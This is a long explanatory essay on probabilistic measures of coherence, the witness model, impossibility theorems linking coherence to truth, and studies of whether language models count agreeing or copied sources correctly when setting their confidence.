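Other people's intuitions may differ. *Probabilistic coherence measures* (Koscholke and Jekel, 2017) tested people on cases from the philosophical literature and found that a measure by William Roche predicted their judgments best. For two statements, Roche's measure is the average of P(A | B) and P(B | A), without the subtraction in Douven and Meijs's formula. It gives the party where B avoids A a score of 0.73 and the other party 0.43, so it rates the party with more overlap as more coherent in the case that Hartmann and Trpin find clear.

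Hartmann and Trpin propose choosing the coherence measure that best identifies true sets of statements. The proofs discussed later concern whether any measure can do this in general. The criterion has a drawback for researchers testing whether a model follows coherence or truth. They need cases where the two differ, and a measure selected for its correlation with truth makes those cases harder to find.

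### Sets of more than two statements

Real prompts usually contain several premises, and the measures differ more as the set grows. Overlap and Shogenji's ratio extend easily to larger sets. Overlap divides the joint probability of all the statements by the probability that at least one is true, and Shogenji's ratio divides it by the product of their separate probabilities. A third witness who accuses Steve raises Shogenji's ratio from 10 to 100 and leaves overlap at 1.

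Adding a statement can never raise overlap, because it can't raise the probability that all the statements are true or lower the probability that at least one is. This is awkward when the new statement explains the others. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals: 49 birds that fly, one penguin, and 50 other animals that can't fly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin leaves overlap at 0.01 but raises Shogenji's ratio from 0.04 to 3.9.

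The measures of Fitelson and of Douven and Meijs compare every part of the set with every other part that shares no statement with it, then average the results. Four statements give 50 such comparisons. For the student and the octogenarian, 18 of these compare one half of the story with the other and come out negative. The other 32 are positive, and Douven and Meijs's measure gives the whole story a score of 0.34, well above neutral. Shogenji's ratio gives it 0.001/0.0001 = 10, the same score as two witnesses who accuse Steve. The story's overlap is 0.005, which is much closer to how coherent most readers find it. The example that refuted Lewis's definition is therefore also evidence against several later measures.

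The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further objections that Olsson made to measures of this type in 2022, including that they require a lot of computation and that it is difficult to assess all the probabilities. Ten statements require 57,002 comparisons, which need 1,023 separate probabilities. Assessing that many is hard for a person and takes a language model a lot of computation.

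### Applying a measure to a model's confidence

In the herbal extract example, P(H) = 0.14, P(E) = 0.1 and P(H | E) = 0.95, so the joint probability is 0.095. The claim and the premise have an overlap of 0.66, a Shogenji ratio of 6.8, a Fitelson score of 0.94 and a Douven and Meijs score of 0.69. All four scores depend only on the probabilities of what the statements assert, so they would be the same if the user had invented the trial or were only supposing it.

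Whether a set of statements is coherent may depend on whose probabilities are used. An experimenter can build those probabilities into the case, as with the ten suspects, where anyone can count the names. For claims about medicine or history, the natural choice is the model's own probabilities, because the hypothesis is that the statements are coherent by the model's own estimates. The experimenter should collect these in separate prompts, before the model has seen the user's message, because the message may otherwise have already changed the probabilities that are supposed to explain its effect.

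A model's own probabilities may also violate the laws that the formulas assume. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the requirement to have consistent probabilities doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict text, but does apply to one further trained for truthfulness. Small violations can greatly change the calculated coherence. If the model in the worked example put the joint probability at 0.12 instead of 0.095, it would rate "H and E" as more probable than E alone, which is impossible, and the calculated overlap would rise from 0.66 to 1.

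A safer way to get the joint probability is to multiply P(E) by P(H | E), asking for P(H | E) with a prompt that begins "Suppose". The product can't exceed P(E), but it can exceed the model's figure for P(H), so the experimenter needs to check for that. For a longer set of statements, the experimenter asks for the probability of each statement given the ones before it, one question per statement, and multiplies the answers.

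Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had assigned themselves, such as "true" or "false" for each claim in a list. Their algorithm searched for labels that scored high on an alternative measure of coherence, *mutual predictability*, which is the sum of each label's log probability given all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this sum to a quick-to-compute substitute that physicists use for the joint probability, and sets out conditions under which the two roughly agree.

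However, mutual predictability has the same flaw as Lewis's definition when used as a measure of coherence. Each of the four statements about the student and the octogenarian is certain given the other three, so the set gets the highest possible score, even though the probability that all four are true is 0.001. Wen and colleagues knew their score could reward bad sets of labels, such as one that gives every item the same label, so they subtracted a penalty for logical contradictions. The penalty wouldn't lower the score for these four statements, which are consistent because one person in the town is both a student and an octogenarian.

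#### Coherence and truth as rival predictors

With a coherence score for each item, a researcher can fit a regression to the model's confidence after it has read the premises:

log-odds of confidence = b₀ + b₁ × coherence + b₂ × truth

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A large b₁ with b₂ near zero would mean the model's confidence follows coherence and carries little further information about truth. The items should come from a crossed test, so that coherence and truth aren't correlated.

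A model that trusts the user's statements as much as it should could also produce a large b₁, so the regression should include P(H | A), calculated from a stated track record. Adding the model's confidence when it isn't given the premises would show how much of any effect of truth comes from what the model already knew.

Coherence is also hard to separate from plain support, because every measure above rises with P(H | E) when P(H) and P(E) are fixed. The experimenter therefore has to vary P(E) too. If the trial had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, while P(H) stayed at 0.14 and P(H | E) at 0.95, overlap would fall from 0.66 to 0.07 and Shogenji's ratio would stay at 6.8. If a model's confidence also stayed the same, that confidence would be tracking support or Shogenji's ratio rather than overlap.

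*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a regression with a similar structure on 72,000 confidence ratings that models gave when judging whether items had been perceived or imagined. The predictors included the accuracy of each judgment and the relatedness of the material. In an experiment with a delay before the judgment, accuracy did not significantly predict confidence. Relatedness did, but each extra unit multiplied the odds of a higher rating by only 1.01. The size of that effect depends on the range of the relatedness scale, so a study of coherence and truth should put both predictors on a common scale before comparing them. The strongest predictor by far was which model gave the rating, which is a reason to fit a separate regression for each model.

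A literature search in December 2026 found no study that used any of these coherence measures to predict a language model's confidence. The closest, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), trained classifiers on the internal activations of 12 models to estimate how probable each model found a statement P, both alone and in sentences of the form "Given x, P". A belief's stability is the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, that leave the belief's probability above a threshold for belief. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenges from a user than more stable beliefs held with similar probability.

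This is evidence that a model's responses depend on how statements relate to each other, as well as on its confidence in each one. But stability differs from coherence, because an irrelevant statement that leaves a belief unchanged counts towards its stability as much as a statement that strongly supports it. The study also tested how far beliefs moved under challenge, and didn't compare coherence and truth as explanations of confidence.

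In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) had models read a set of statements and identify which pairs were consistent and which conflicted, as a first step towards choosing which statements to accept. They used a theory of coherence by the philosopher Paul Thagard that doesn't involve probabilities, and they didn't measure confidence. A simple first experiment on confidence would give a model the cases that Koscholke and Jekel gave to people, ask how well the statements fit together and how likely they are to be true, and see which measure predicts each answer.

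## When agreement among reports is evidence of truth

Adding a statement to a story can make the story more coherent but less likely to be true. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield (1994) illustrated this with a detective who believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses say they saw him commit it. Another credible witness says she saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that this witness saw the twin. The new belief resolves the conflict, so the detective's beliefs fit together better. But the larger set of beliefs is less likely to be entirely true than the original set, because it also requires that the witness saw a twin.

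A measure of coherence is *truth-conducive* if more coherence means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence isn't truth-conducive. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, objects that by their standard nobody could become better justified by collecting evidence, since every new belief is one more that could be false. Merricks considers the probability of particular beliefs instead. In Klein and Warfield's example, a detective suspects Dunnit of murder, then learns that he has an identical twin whom the alibi witness mistook for him. This makes it more probable that Dunnit is guilty.

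Olsson also considers the whole set of statements, but compares the probability that they are true given that someone reported or believed them. Klein and Warfield used the probability before any reports, which leaves out the detective's evidence for the twin and the witnesses' reports for the rest. This is the step from P(H) to P(H | A) again, with several statements instead of one. A further report adds evidence as well as another statement that could be false, so the longer story may be more probable than the shorter one.

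### The witness model

To calculate that probability, Bovens and Hartmann consider n independent sources, each of which reports one statement. All the sources are equally reliable, and their reliability enters the formula as

x = P(report | statement false) / P(report | statement true)

Here x is the reciprocal of the earlier reliability ratio, so a user with a ratio of 4 has an x of 0.25. A source with x = 0 never asserts a falsehood, and a report from a source with x = 1 provides no evidence.

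The other ingredient is how the statements hang together. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n statements are false. Then a₀ is the probability that they are all true, aₙ is the probability that they are all false, and a₀ to aₙ add up to 1. The probability that all the statements are true, given all the reports, is

P(all true | all reported) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

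To see why, suppose a source asserts a true statement with probability p and a false one with probability px. If exactly i statements are false, the sources make all n reports with probability pⁿxⁱ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that every statement is true is the weight of the case with no false statements, a₀pⁿ, divided by the total weight of all the cases. The factor pⁿ appears in every weight and cancels, leaving a factor of x for each false statement.

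Coherence affects the result through the values of aᵢ. Take the ten equally likely suspects again, with two witnesses and x = 0.25. If both witnesses name Steve, their reports are either both true (probability 0.1) or both false (0.9), and the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0625) = 0.64. If one says it was Steve, Martin or David and the other says it was Steve, John or James, exactly one report is false with probability 0.4 and both are false with probability 0.5. The formula then gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.0625) = 0.43. In each case, both reports are true only if Steve did it. The agreeing witnesses make his guilt more probable because, if he is innocent, both must be wrong. The more coherent set of reports isn't always the more probable one, and which of two sets is more probable can change when the sources become more reliable.

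The formula also shows why Klein and Warfield's argument fails. Suppose the 100 animals that Tweety could be are now 48 birds that fly, an ostrich, a penguin and 50 animals that aren't birds and can't fly. The probability that Tweety is a bird and can't fly is 0.02. Adding that Tweety is a penguin halves it to 0.01. But if a separate source with x = 0.25 reports each statement, adding the penguin report raises the probability that all the reports are true from 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25) = 0.08 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.0625) = 0.14. The probability rises because, if Tweety isn't a flightless bird, the penguin report must be false as well as one of the first two.

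### Two conditions on the sources

Agreement helps only if each source has some credibility on its own, meaning x is below 1. At x = 1, the denominator is a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ, which equals 1, so the formula gives a₀ no matter how many sources there are or how well their statements fit together. At x = 0, the statements are certainly true, so coherence can't make them more probable.

The sources must also be independent. In Olsson's example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Peter's report makes us more likely to expect Helen's, because criminals are more likely to own a gun. The reports are still independent if what Helen says depends only on whether Robert has a gun. They aren't independent if Helen has talked to Peter and wants to back him up. C. I. Lewis pointed out that if independence weren't required, unreliable witnesses could serve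 the truth by getting together and agreeing on a story. Olsson adds that if one witness slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts.

### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis thought that agreement could make a story highly probable even if each witness was rather unreliable. A false witness has many stories to choose from, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. But Lewis insisted that each report must have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that reports don't need it. He argued that if the witnesses are independent and their reports agree enough, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth.

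Agreement can be unlikely whether or not the story is true, which is a problem for BonJour's argument. Suppose two witnesses each pick one of the ten suspects at random. The probability that they both name Steve is 1/100 whether he is guilty or innocent, so the probability of his guilt stays at 0.1 when they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer gave the first proof along these lines in 1997. Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different statements.

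Huemer later decided that the proof doesn't refute BonJour. *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007) derives a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can together raise the probability of what they report, and Huemer explains it in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. The independence requirement was meant to exclude collusion, but a weaker condition is enough for BonJour's argument: once one witness has asserted a statement, the other must be more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.

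For example, suppose that each witness asserts a statement half the time, whether it is true or not. If it is true, both assert it with probability 0.4 and both stay silent with probability 0.4. If it is false, both probabilities are 0.1. Either witness alone provides no evidence, but if the statement has a prior probability of 0.1, its probability rises to 0.31 when both assert it, and also when both stay silent. Huemer shows that some such effect is unavoidable if neither witness alone provides evidence.

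Huemer solves this by redefining a witness with no credibility as one whose assertion makes no difference to a claim's probability if the other witness is known not to have made the same assertion. This avoids the absurd result about silence, but it concedes most of what Lewis wanted. Before anyone has heard from the other witness, that witness might still agree, which would raise the probability, or might not, which would leave it where it was before the first assertion. The first assertion therefore already raises the probability somewhat, so the witness who made it has some credibility in Lewis's sense. In ordinary cases, then, agreement amplifies credibility that the sources already have.

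The earlier test with a source that does no better than chance therefore extends to several such sources. If their errors are independent, a model's confidence shouldn't rise no matter how many of them agree.

### One source three times

Most prompts are more likely to violate independence than credibility. Suppose a statement has a prior probability of 0.1 and every source has x = 0.25. When n independent sources make the same statement, only a₀ and aₙ are above zero, and the formula becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25ⁿ). When one source repeats itself, only the first report raises the probability.

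| Times the statement appears | Independent sources | One source repeating itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

The content is equally coherent in both columns, because the measures in the previous section depend only on the statements' content. Huemer uses the same contrast to argue that coherence should also depend on who makes the statements. Under either definition, an experimenter can keep the content fixed and change only the number of independent sources. A model whose confidence moves to 0.88 in both cases is counting repetitions as evidence.

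A user who supplies several premises is usually close to a single source. If wishful thinking has led the user with the herbal extract to be mistaken about the trial, it may also have affected the account of the three colleagues. But several statements from one person can be stronger evidence than one. Suppose the earlier user, who has a 0.6 chance of being reliable and otherwise decides by coin toss what to assert, makes three different statements that are either all true (probability 0.1) or all false. If an unreliable user tosses a separate coin for each statement, the probability of all three assertions is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65 if the statements are true and 0.05 if they are false, so the probability that the statements are true, given that the user made them, is 0.59. If an unreliable user tosses one coin for all three statements, that probability is 0.31.

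The text of documents that a model retrieves from the web often doesn't show whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves with a small example that this can make error unavoidable. Two reports agree that a statement is true. The statement has a prior probability of 0.5, and each report has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The probability that the statement is true is then 0.700 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

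A model can still allow for the possibility of copying. Suppose three documents make a statement whose prior probability is 0.1. Before reading them, the model considers it equally likely that they are independent or that two copy the third. Each original source asserts the statement with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the statement is true is then 0.41, which is much closer to the 0.31 it would be if copying were certain than to the 0.88 it would be if the documents were known to be independent. The agreement raises the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.82, because copies always agree and independent sources often don't.

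Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet in the sample. Most of the labelled copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were missing from the sample and the software couldn't detect copies reworded by a language model.

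*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a practical test of independence, which is to trace each document's support for the claim to its original source. Two articles based on the same press release count as one source, but two articles about the same event count as two if their reporters gathered the facts separately. This test can miss a shared origin that neither document mentions.

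### Do models count sources or repetitions?

Some current models can do the calculation almost perfectly when the prompt supplies all the quantities. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated the prior, each report's 0.65 chance of being correct, and how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. The table shows how many independent reports would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source.

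| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three reports that were bound to agree as almost three separate pieces of evidence. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, so its answers stayed too close to the prior.

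Telling a model to count each source only once isn't a general solution. When Shao and colleagues did this, Claude Haiku 5.5 became more accurate for fully correlated reports but less accurate for uncorrelated ones. The two strongest models followed the instruction, so their answers got worse whenever reports from the same source carried separate information.

The evidence is less favourable for ordinary prompts, which don't state correlations, though it comes from older models. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people in reports from invented news outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story didn't significantly change either model's acceptance rate.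 The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to the reports and had no other sign of which claims were true.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After three copies with the note, it accepted none. That looks like an overcorrection, since three reprints provide as much evidence as one report. But when the models could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, which is close to treating the copies as one source.

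These are yes-or-no judgments, which can hide changes in confidence. In *GraphEcho* (2026), models assessed claims using networks in which several paths could lead back to one original source. When the evidence conflicted, extra paths to a supporting source raised the probability GPT-5-mini gave the claim, but didn't change how often it judged the claim supported. Without conflicting evidence, the model lowered its probability when there were more paths to one source and raised it when there were more original sources.

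## Proofs that no coherence measure tracks truth in general

Bovens and Hartmann proved that no probabilistic measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more probable, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. The rule seems plausible because it holds in some simple cases. For example, when two witnesses both name Steve, their reports are more likely to be true than when they give longer lists that overlap only on him.

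### Four conditions that conflict

Bovens and Hartmann start from four conditions, each of which looks reasonable:

- *Separability*: if one set of statements is at least as coherent as another, it is at least as likely to be true, other things being equal.
- *Holism*: sets of any size have a degree of coherence, not just single statements compared with background beliefs.
- *Ordering*: for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and if A is at least as coherent as B and B as C, then A is at least as coherent as C.
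- *Probabilism*: the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its statements and their combinations, and not on who reported them.

The proof compares two pairs of statements. In an example with twenty equally likely suspects, the first pair comes from two witnesses who each list eleven suspects, with four names on both lists. In the second pair, each witness lists three suspects, and two names are on both lists. Reliability here is 1 − x, where x is the probability that a source asserts a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the statement is true. A source with a reliability of 0.90 is therefore ten times as likely to assert a statement if it is true as if it is false, and one with a reliability of 0.50 is twice as likely.

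| Reports | Prior: both true | Prior: one false | Prior: both false | Both true, given reports (reliability 0.90) | Both true, given reports (reliability 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Short lists | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The last two columns come from the witness formula. For the long lists at a reliability of 0.90, it gives 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01) = 0.74.

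By Holism and Ordering, one pair of lists must be at least as coherent as the other. By Probabilism, this ranking depends only on the lists, so it is the same for good and bad witnesses. Separability then requires the higher-ranked pair to be at least as probable at both levels of reliability. But each pair is less probable than the other at one of these levels, so the four conditions can't all be true. The proof doesn't depend on any particular measure of coherence.

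The ranking reverses because the witnesses' reliability determines which mistakes matter most. At a reliability of 0.90, each false report divides the weight of a case by ten, so the main alternative to two true reports is a single false one, which is much more likely with the long lists. At 0.50, each false report only halves the weight, so the case where both reports are false matters more, and that case is much more likely with the short lists. Both pairs have a probability of 0.45 when each witness is exactly three times as likely to assert a truth as a falsehood.

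Overlap is 0.22 for the long lists and 0.50 for the short ones, and Shogenji's ratio is 0.66 and 4.44 respectively. Both measures rank the short lists higher, which is correct for the reliable witnesses but incorrect for the unreliable ones. A measure that ranked the long lists higher would be wrong for the reliable witnesses instead.

### Holding the joint prior fixed

The comparison may seem unfair, because the long lists start with twice the joint probability of the short ones. Bovens and Hartmann accept that this could count among the "other things" that have to be equal. For pairs, that solves the problem. If a₀ is the same for both pairs, the witness formula can be written as

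P(both true | both reported) = a₀ / (a₀ + (1 − a₀)x² + a₁(x − x²))

Only a₁, the probability that exactly one statement is false, now differs between the pairs. A lower a₁ gives a higher probability at every reliability between 0 and 1. It also gives a higher overlap, a₀ / (a₀ + a₁), so overlap ranks such pairs correctly.

Shogenji's ratio doesn't always behave in this way, although Bovens and Hartmann write that all existing measures do. Suppose two pairs of statements each have a joint probability of 0.1. The statements in one pair have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and those in the other have 0.3 each. Shogenji's ratio is higher for the unequal pair (1.67) than for the equal one (1.11), but the equal pair is more probable because its a₁ is lower (0.4 rather than 0.5).

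With three statements, the ranking can reverse even if the joint prior is fixed:

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given reports (0.90) | All true, given reports (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Triple B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The ranking changes when the sources are more reliable, each five times as likely to assert a truth as a falsehood. Overlap is 0.11 for Triple A and 0.05 for Triple B, so it now ranks the two triples in the wrong order.

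For larger sets, Bovens and Hartmann give a recipe for building such cases. Take a set of n statements and a number k from 2 to n − 2, where exactly k statements are false with some probability above zero. Take a small amount of probability, 3d, away from that case. Give d of it to the case with k − 1 false statements and 2d to the case with k + 1. The denominator of the witness formula then changes by

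d × xᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − x)(1 − 2x)

This is positive if x is below 0.5 and negative if x is between 0.5 and 1. The joint prior hasn't changed, but the new set is less probable than the original if the sources are more than twice as likely to assert truths as falsehoods, and more probable if they are between one and two times as likely.

### Olsson's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann's proof treats the reliability of the sources as fixed and known. In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) considers witnesses whose reliability is uncertain. Two independent witnesses both assert the same claim, H, which has a prior probability of h. Each witness is reliable with probability r. A reliable witness asserts H if it is true and doesn't if it is false, while an unreliable one asserts it with probability h either way. The probability of the claim after both reports is

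P(H | both reports) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

As h rises from 0 to 1, this probability first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at h = r / (1 + r). An improbable claim starts at a disadvantage, but two unreliable witnesses are also unlikely to both assert it by chance. Which of these effects is stronger depends on r. With ten suspects, the results are:

| Reports | Shogenji's ratio | P(H \| both reports), r = 0.6 | P(H \| both reports), r = 0.1 |
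|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve" twice (h = 0.1) | 10 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" twice (h = 0.3) | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

Because both witnesses assert H, the coherence of their reports can depend only on h. Olsson proves that any measure that gives different scores for different values of h will sometimes give the higher score to the claim that is less probable after the reports. Suppose a measure gives different scores to two priors below 1/2. If the lower prior gets the higher score, the measure is wrong when r is small enough that the lowest point of the curve is below both priors, because the claim with the higher prior is then more probable after the reports. If the higher prior gets the higher score, the measure is wrong when r is close enough to 1. The lowest point approaches 1/2 as r approaches 1, so it is then above both priors, and the claim with the lower prior is more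 probable after the reports.

A measure that never makes such a mistake must therefore give every prior below 1/2 the same score. It must give higher priors that score too. If some higher prior had a better score, a claim with a prior close enough to zero would be more probable after the reports than the claim with the higher prior, because its probability after the reports approaches 1 as its prior approaches zero. If the higher prior had a worse score, a small enough r would bring the lowest point of the curve close to zero, so a claim with the better score would be less probable than the claim with the higher prior.

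Overlap and Fitelson's measure give every full agreement a score of 1, so this theorem doesn't rule them out, but for the same reason they can't help anyone decide which agreement to believe. For full agreements, Shogenji's ratio is 1/h and Douven and Meijs's measure is 1 − h. Both vary with h, so the theorem rules them out.

Olsson describes his result and Bovens and Hartmann's as logically unrelated. The two results make different assumptions about reliability and hold different things fixed. Olsson fixes only the initial chance of reliability. He does not fix h because it is the joint prior, and fixing it would also fix every coherence score. His proof covers any two priors, while Bovens and Hartmann's covers particular sets of weights. Olsson's proof also applies directly to the probability of a single claim that two sources repeat, which is closer to a user's question than the probability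 that a whole set of statements is true.

### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

Coherence could still help by showing which sources to trust, and in Olsson's model it does. When r = 0.1, the probability that a given witness is reliable rises to 0.17 if both witnesses name Steve, but only to 0.12 if they agree on three names. Shogenji's ratio therefore ranks these two agreements correctly as signs of reliability, even though it misranks them as signs of truth.

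The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Olsson and Stefan Schubert found this link between coherence and reliability for some measures in 2007, at least in a standard case. In 2012, Schubert proved that no measure has it in general. So a user whose statements fit together very well is not guaranteed to be more reliable than someone whose statements fit together less well.

### Which condition to give up

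Bovens and Hartmann compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no way of combining voters' rankings can satisfy four minimal conditions. They would give up Ordering, because they think some sets can't be compared. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a way to do this by comparing the probability of a set, given the reports, with what that probability would be if all the statements were equivalent and had the same joint prior. One set is more coherent than another only if it does better on this comparison at every level of reliability. By this test, the short lists are more coherent than the long ones, but Triples A and B can't be ranked.

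Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, object that the ranking can reverse even when it is obvious which set is more coherent. Their example compares "This chair is brown", "Electrons are negatively charged" and "Today is Thursday" with "This bird is black", "This bird is a crow" and "This bird has a lifelong mate". They choose probabilities that make the first three statements independent and the bird statements mutually supporting, and that give both sets the same joint prior. At some levels of reliability, the unrelated statements are still more likely to be true.

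#### Treating reversals as ties

Meijs and Douven's first suggestion is to keep Ordering and treat any two sets whose ranking reverses as equally coherent. Olsson makes the same point about Bovens and Hartmann's proof. Treating such sets as equally coherent requires a weaker form of Separability, in which a more coherent set must be more probable but equally coherent sets can have different probabilities.

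Treating reversals as ties forces other sets to tie as well. Triple C, with weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60, differs from Triple A only in that 0.05 of the probability has moved from one false statement to three, so C is more probable than A at every reliability between 0 and 1. The ranking of Triple B against A reverses at a likelihood ratio of 5, and its ranking against C reverses at a ratio of 11. If reversals are ties, A ties with B and B ties with C, so Ordering requires A to tie with C. Longer chains of ties connect all triples that have the same joint prior, as long as every number of false statements has some probability. The measure can therefore avoid mistakes only by giving all these triples the same score.

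#### Holding more things fixed

Shogenji suggested holding fixed the product of the statements' individual probabilities. Then a higher value of his ratio always means a higher joint probability. But that follows directly from the ratio's definition, and it concerns the statements' probability before anyone reports them.

For statements that witnesses have reported, Meijs and Douven propose holding each individual probability fixed instead of the joint prior. They knew of no counterexample under this condition, but it is possible to construct one. Suppose each of three witnesses lists six of the twenty suspects:

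| Lists | On all three | On exactly two | On exactly one | On none | All true, given reports (0.90) | All true, given reports (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Scattered | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Every report has a probability of 0.3. The overlapping lists are clearly more coherent, with an overlap of 0.25 against 0.06 and a Shogenji ratio of 3.7 against 1.9. But if the witnesses are reliable, the scattered lists are more likely to be true. A suspect who isn't on all three scattered lists is on at most one, so unless the reports are all true, at least two reliable witnesses must be wrong.

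Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, defends a stricter set of conditions under which Shogenji's ratio does track truth. They hold fixed the product of the individual probabilities, the reliability of the sources, and the probability of receiving all the reports. By Bayes' rule,

P(all true | all reported) = P(all reported | all true) × P(all true) / P(all reported)

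The conditions fix every term on the right-hand side except P(all true). They also fix the denominator of Shogenji's ratio, so the ratio and the probability of the reports' content rise and fall together.

Schubert objected that these conditions leave no room for coherence to vary. Schupbach answered with examples in which coherence does vary. In one, the joint probability of two statements falls from 0.25 to 0.17 while the product of their individual probabilities stays at 0.25, so Shogenji's ratio of the first to the second falls from 1 to 0.68. The probability that both statements are true, given the reports, also falls, from 0.56 to 0.38.

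Olsson would reject these conditions, because he allows an investigator to hold fixed only what can vary independently of coherence. Schupbach replies that this standard is too strict, since a researcher who studies whether diet affects lung cancer should control for smoking even though smoking affects diet. But he concedes that nobody has found the right principle for deciding what to hold fixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding too much fixed could make coherence track truth by definition. The conditions are also of little use for comparing real prompts. The three overlapping reports are more than twice as likely to occur together as the scattered ones when reliability is 0.90, so Schupbach's result doesn't apply to them. Prompts from different users will usually differ in the same way.

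Meijs and Douven also question the definition of reliability. Meijs found a definition under which the ranking never reverses, as long as the joint prior is fixed. But a new definition doesn't change the probabilities for sources whose rates of true and false reports are known, so the ranking of Triples A and B still reverses.

### What the theorems imply for a confidence score

If a model's confidence in a set of statements depended only on their coherence, it would rank the short lists and the long lists in the same order however reliable the witnesses were. But the correct order depends on whether the witnesses are more than three times as likely to assert truths as falsehoods. Giving the model the statements' joint prior probability too would fix this for pairs if the coherence measure were suitable, but not for Triples A and B.

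The size of the confidence score would often be a bigger problem than the ranking. The probabilities of Triples A and B differ by only 0.04 at one reliability and 0.02 at the other, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. But the probability of the short lists is 0.85 with reliable witnesses and 0.29 with unreliable ones. A score based only on coherence is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.28 in one of them.

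A benchmark whose sources were all equally reliable might reveal neither problem, because the right answer depends only on the statements' probabilities once x is fixed. The same scores would be wrong for users more or less reliable than those sources.

The theorems are compatible with a model using coherence together with source reliability. A model that knows x and the probability of each number of false statements can apply the witness formula and get the right answer in every case the formula covers. Coherence can also still be evidence, since agreement between independent and partly reliable witnesses makes a claim more probable.

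Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, however, describes a simple probabilistic model in which the probability of a claim depends only on its prior and on how each piece of evidence bears on it individually. Once these are known, the coherence of the evidence makes no further difference.

The proofs are about formulas, so they can't show whether any language model relies on coherence alone. People may give a set of statements a higher joint probability because the statements seem to fit together. Meijs and Douven suggest asking whether the sets rated higher for this reason are true more often than others, in which case coherence would be a useful guide for those people. Researchers could test this on a language model by comparing its estimates with and without a prompt to consider how well the statements fit.

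### How useful coherence is on average

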